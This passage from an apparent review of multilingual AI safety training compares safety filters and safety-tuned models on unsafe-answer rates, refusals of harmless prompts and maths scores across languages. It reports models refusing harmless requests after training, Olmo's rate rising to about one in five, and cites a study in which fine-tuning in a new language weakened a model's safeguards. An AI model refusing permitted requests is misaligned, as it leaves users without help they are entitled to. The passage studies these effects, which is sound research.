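| Olmo-3-7B, mathematics | 83.0% | 75.6% | 76.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, unsafe answers | 15.9% | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, harmless prompts refused | 4.5% | 14.1% | 5.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 84.0% | 67.9% | 68.5% |

The training clearly made the models safer on these prompts, but its effect on wrongful refusals varied. The two Apertus models refused fewer harmless prompts than before, while Olmo went from refusing about one in 37 to one in five. All four models' mathematics scores fell by between 7 and 16 points. The researchers think this may be partly due to the quality of the ordinary instructions in the training mix.

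Some of the refusals counted as wrongful may have been reasonable. Safety experts who spoke the languages agreed with 91 percent of the harmful labels they checked but only 65 percent of the harmless ones. They often disagreed with a harmless label because the softened request still sounded harmful. This is another reason to base lookalikes on real lawful messages. A genuine M-PESA notice is harmless even if it sounds suspicious, because Safaricom sent it.

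The improvement was about as large in languages left out of the training data as in those included. This suggests that a model may not need safety examples in every language. The result provides much less evidence about local frauds, because financial crimes make up only about 8 percent of the training collection and all of its requests began in English. Prompts with local names make up about 5 percent, so comparing the models before and after training can't show whether those names contributed anything.

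### Training on local material

CultureGuard allows a more direct comparison because Joshi and colleagues trained one version of their filter on adapted data and another on plain translations. The filter labels content as safe or unsafe and does not answer users. Across eight tests, the adapted version averaged 82.78 and the translated version 81.69, a difference of 1.09 points. If local details caused the gain, it should have been largest on CultureGuard's own prompts, some of which were adapted the same way. But the gain there was only 0.74 points, compared with 4.03 on prompts from PolyGuard, which relies heavily on translation. Adapting the data may have helped a little, but perhaps by adding variety rather than local knowledge.

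The filter also did much worse in languages that were not in its training data. In UbuntuGuard, where it had to judge whether an assistant had followed the rules, its F1 score was 86.76 out of 100 in English and 67.00 when both the rules and the conversation were in African languages.

Data built from local material look somewhat more promising. Lemofouet and colleagues describe LionGuard 2, a filter for Singapore that includes local categories of harm and examples in Singlish, the local form of English. It did better than commercial filters across 17 tests, and adding carelessly translated data made it worse. Azime and colleagues trained filters on AfriGuard that were competitive with models up to 30 times larger. They also report that training chat models on AfriGuard substantially improved safety.

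Improving a model's command of a language can also create risks. In AfriGuard, as in the Yoruba tests described earlier, models often failed to help with harmful requests because they used the language badly, not because they refused. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a study in which training on harmless examples in a new language weakened a model's safeguards. A developer who adds a language therefore needs to repeat the safety tests, including any on local fraud.

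A few projects have trained models specifically on regional fraud, all to detect or analyse it. The Taiwanese classifier Breeze Guard and the small Korean models, both described earlier, beat general models at this, although their training material resembled the tests.

None of these studies trained a general chatbot to refuse to help with local frauds and to warn users about them, and none compared such a chatbot with a copy trained on extra Western examples, as proposed at the start. The Korean police corpus is probably large enough for that comparison, but its real conversations are not public, so for now only the researchers and the police could use them to run it.
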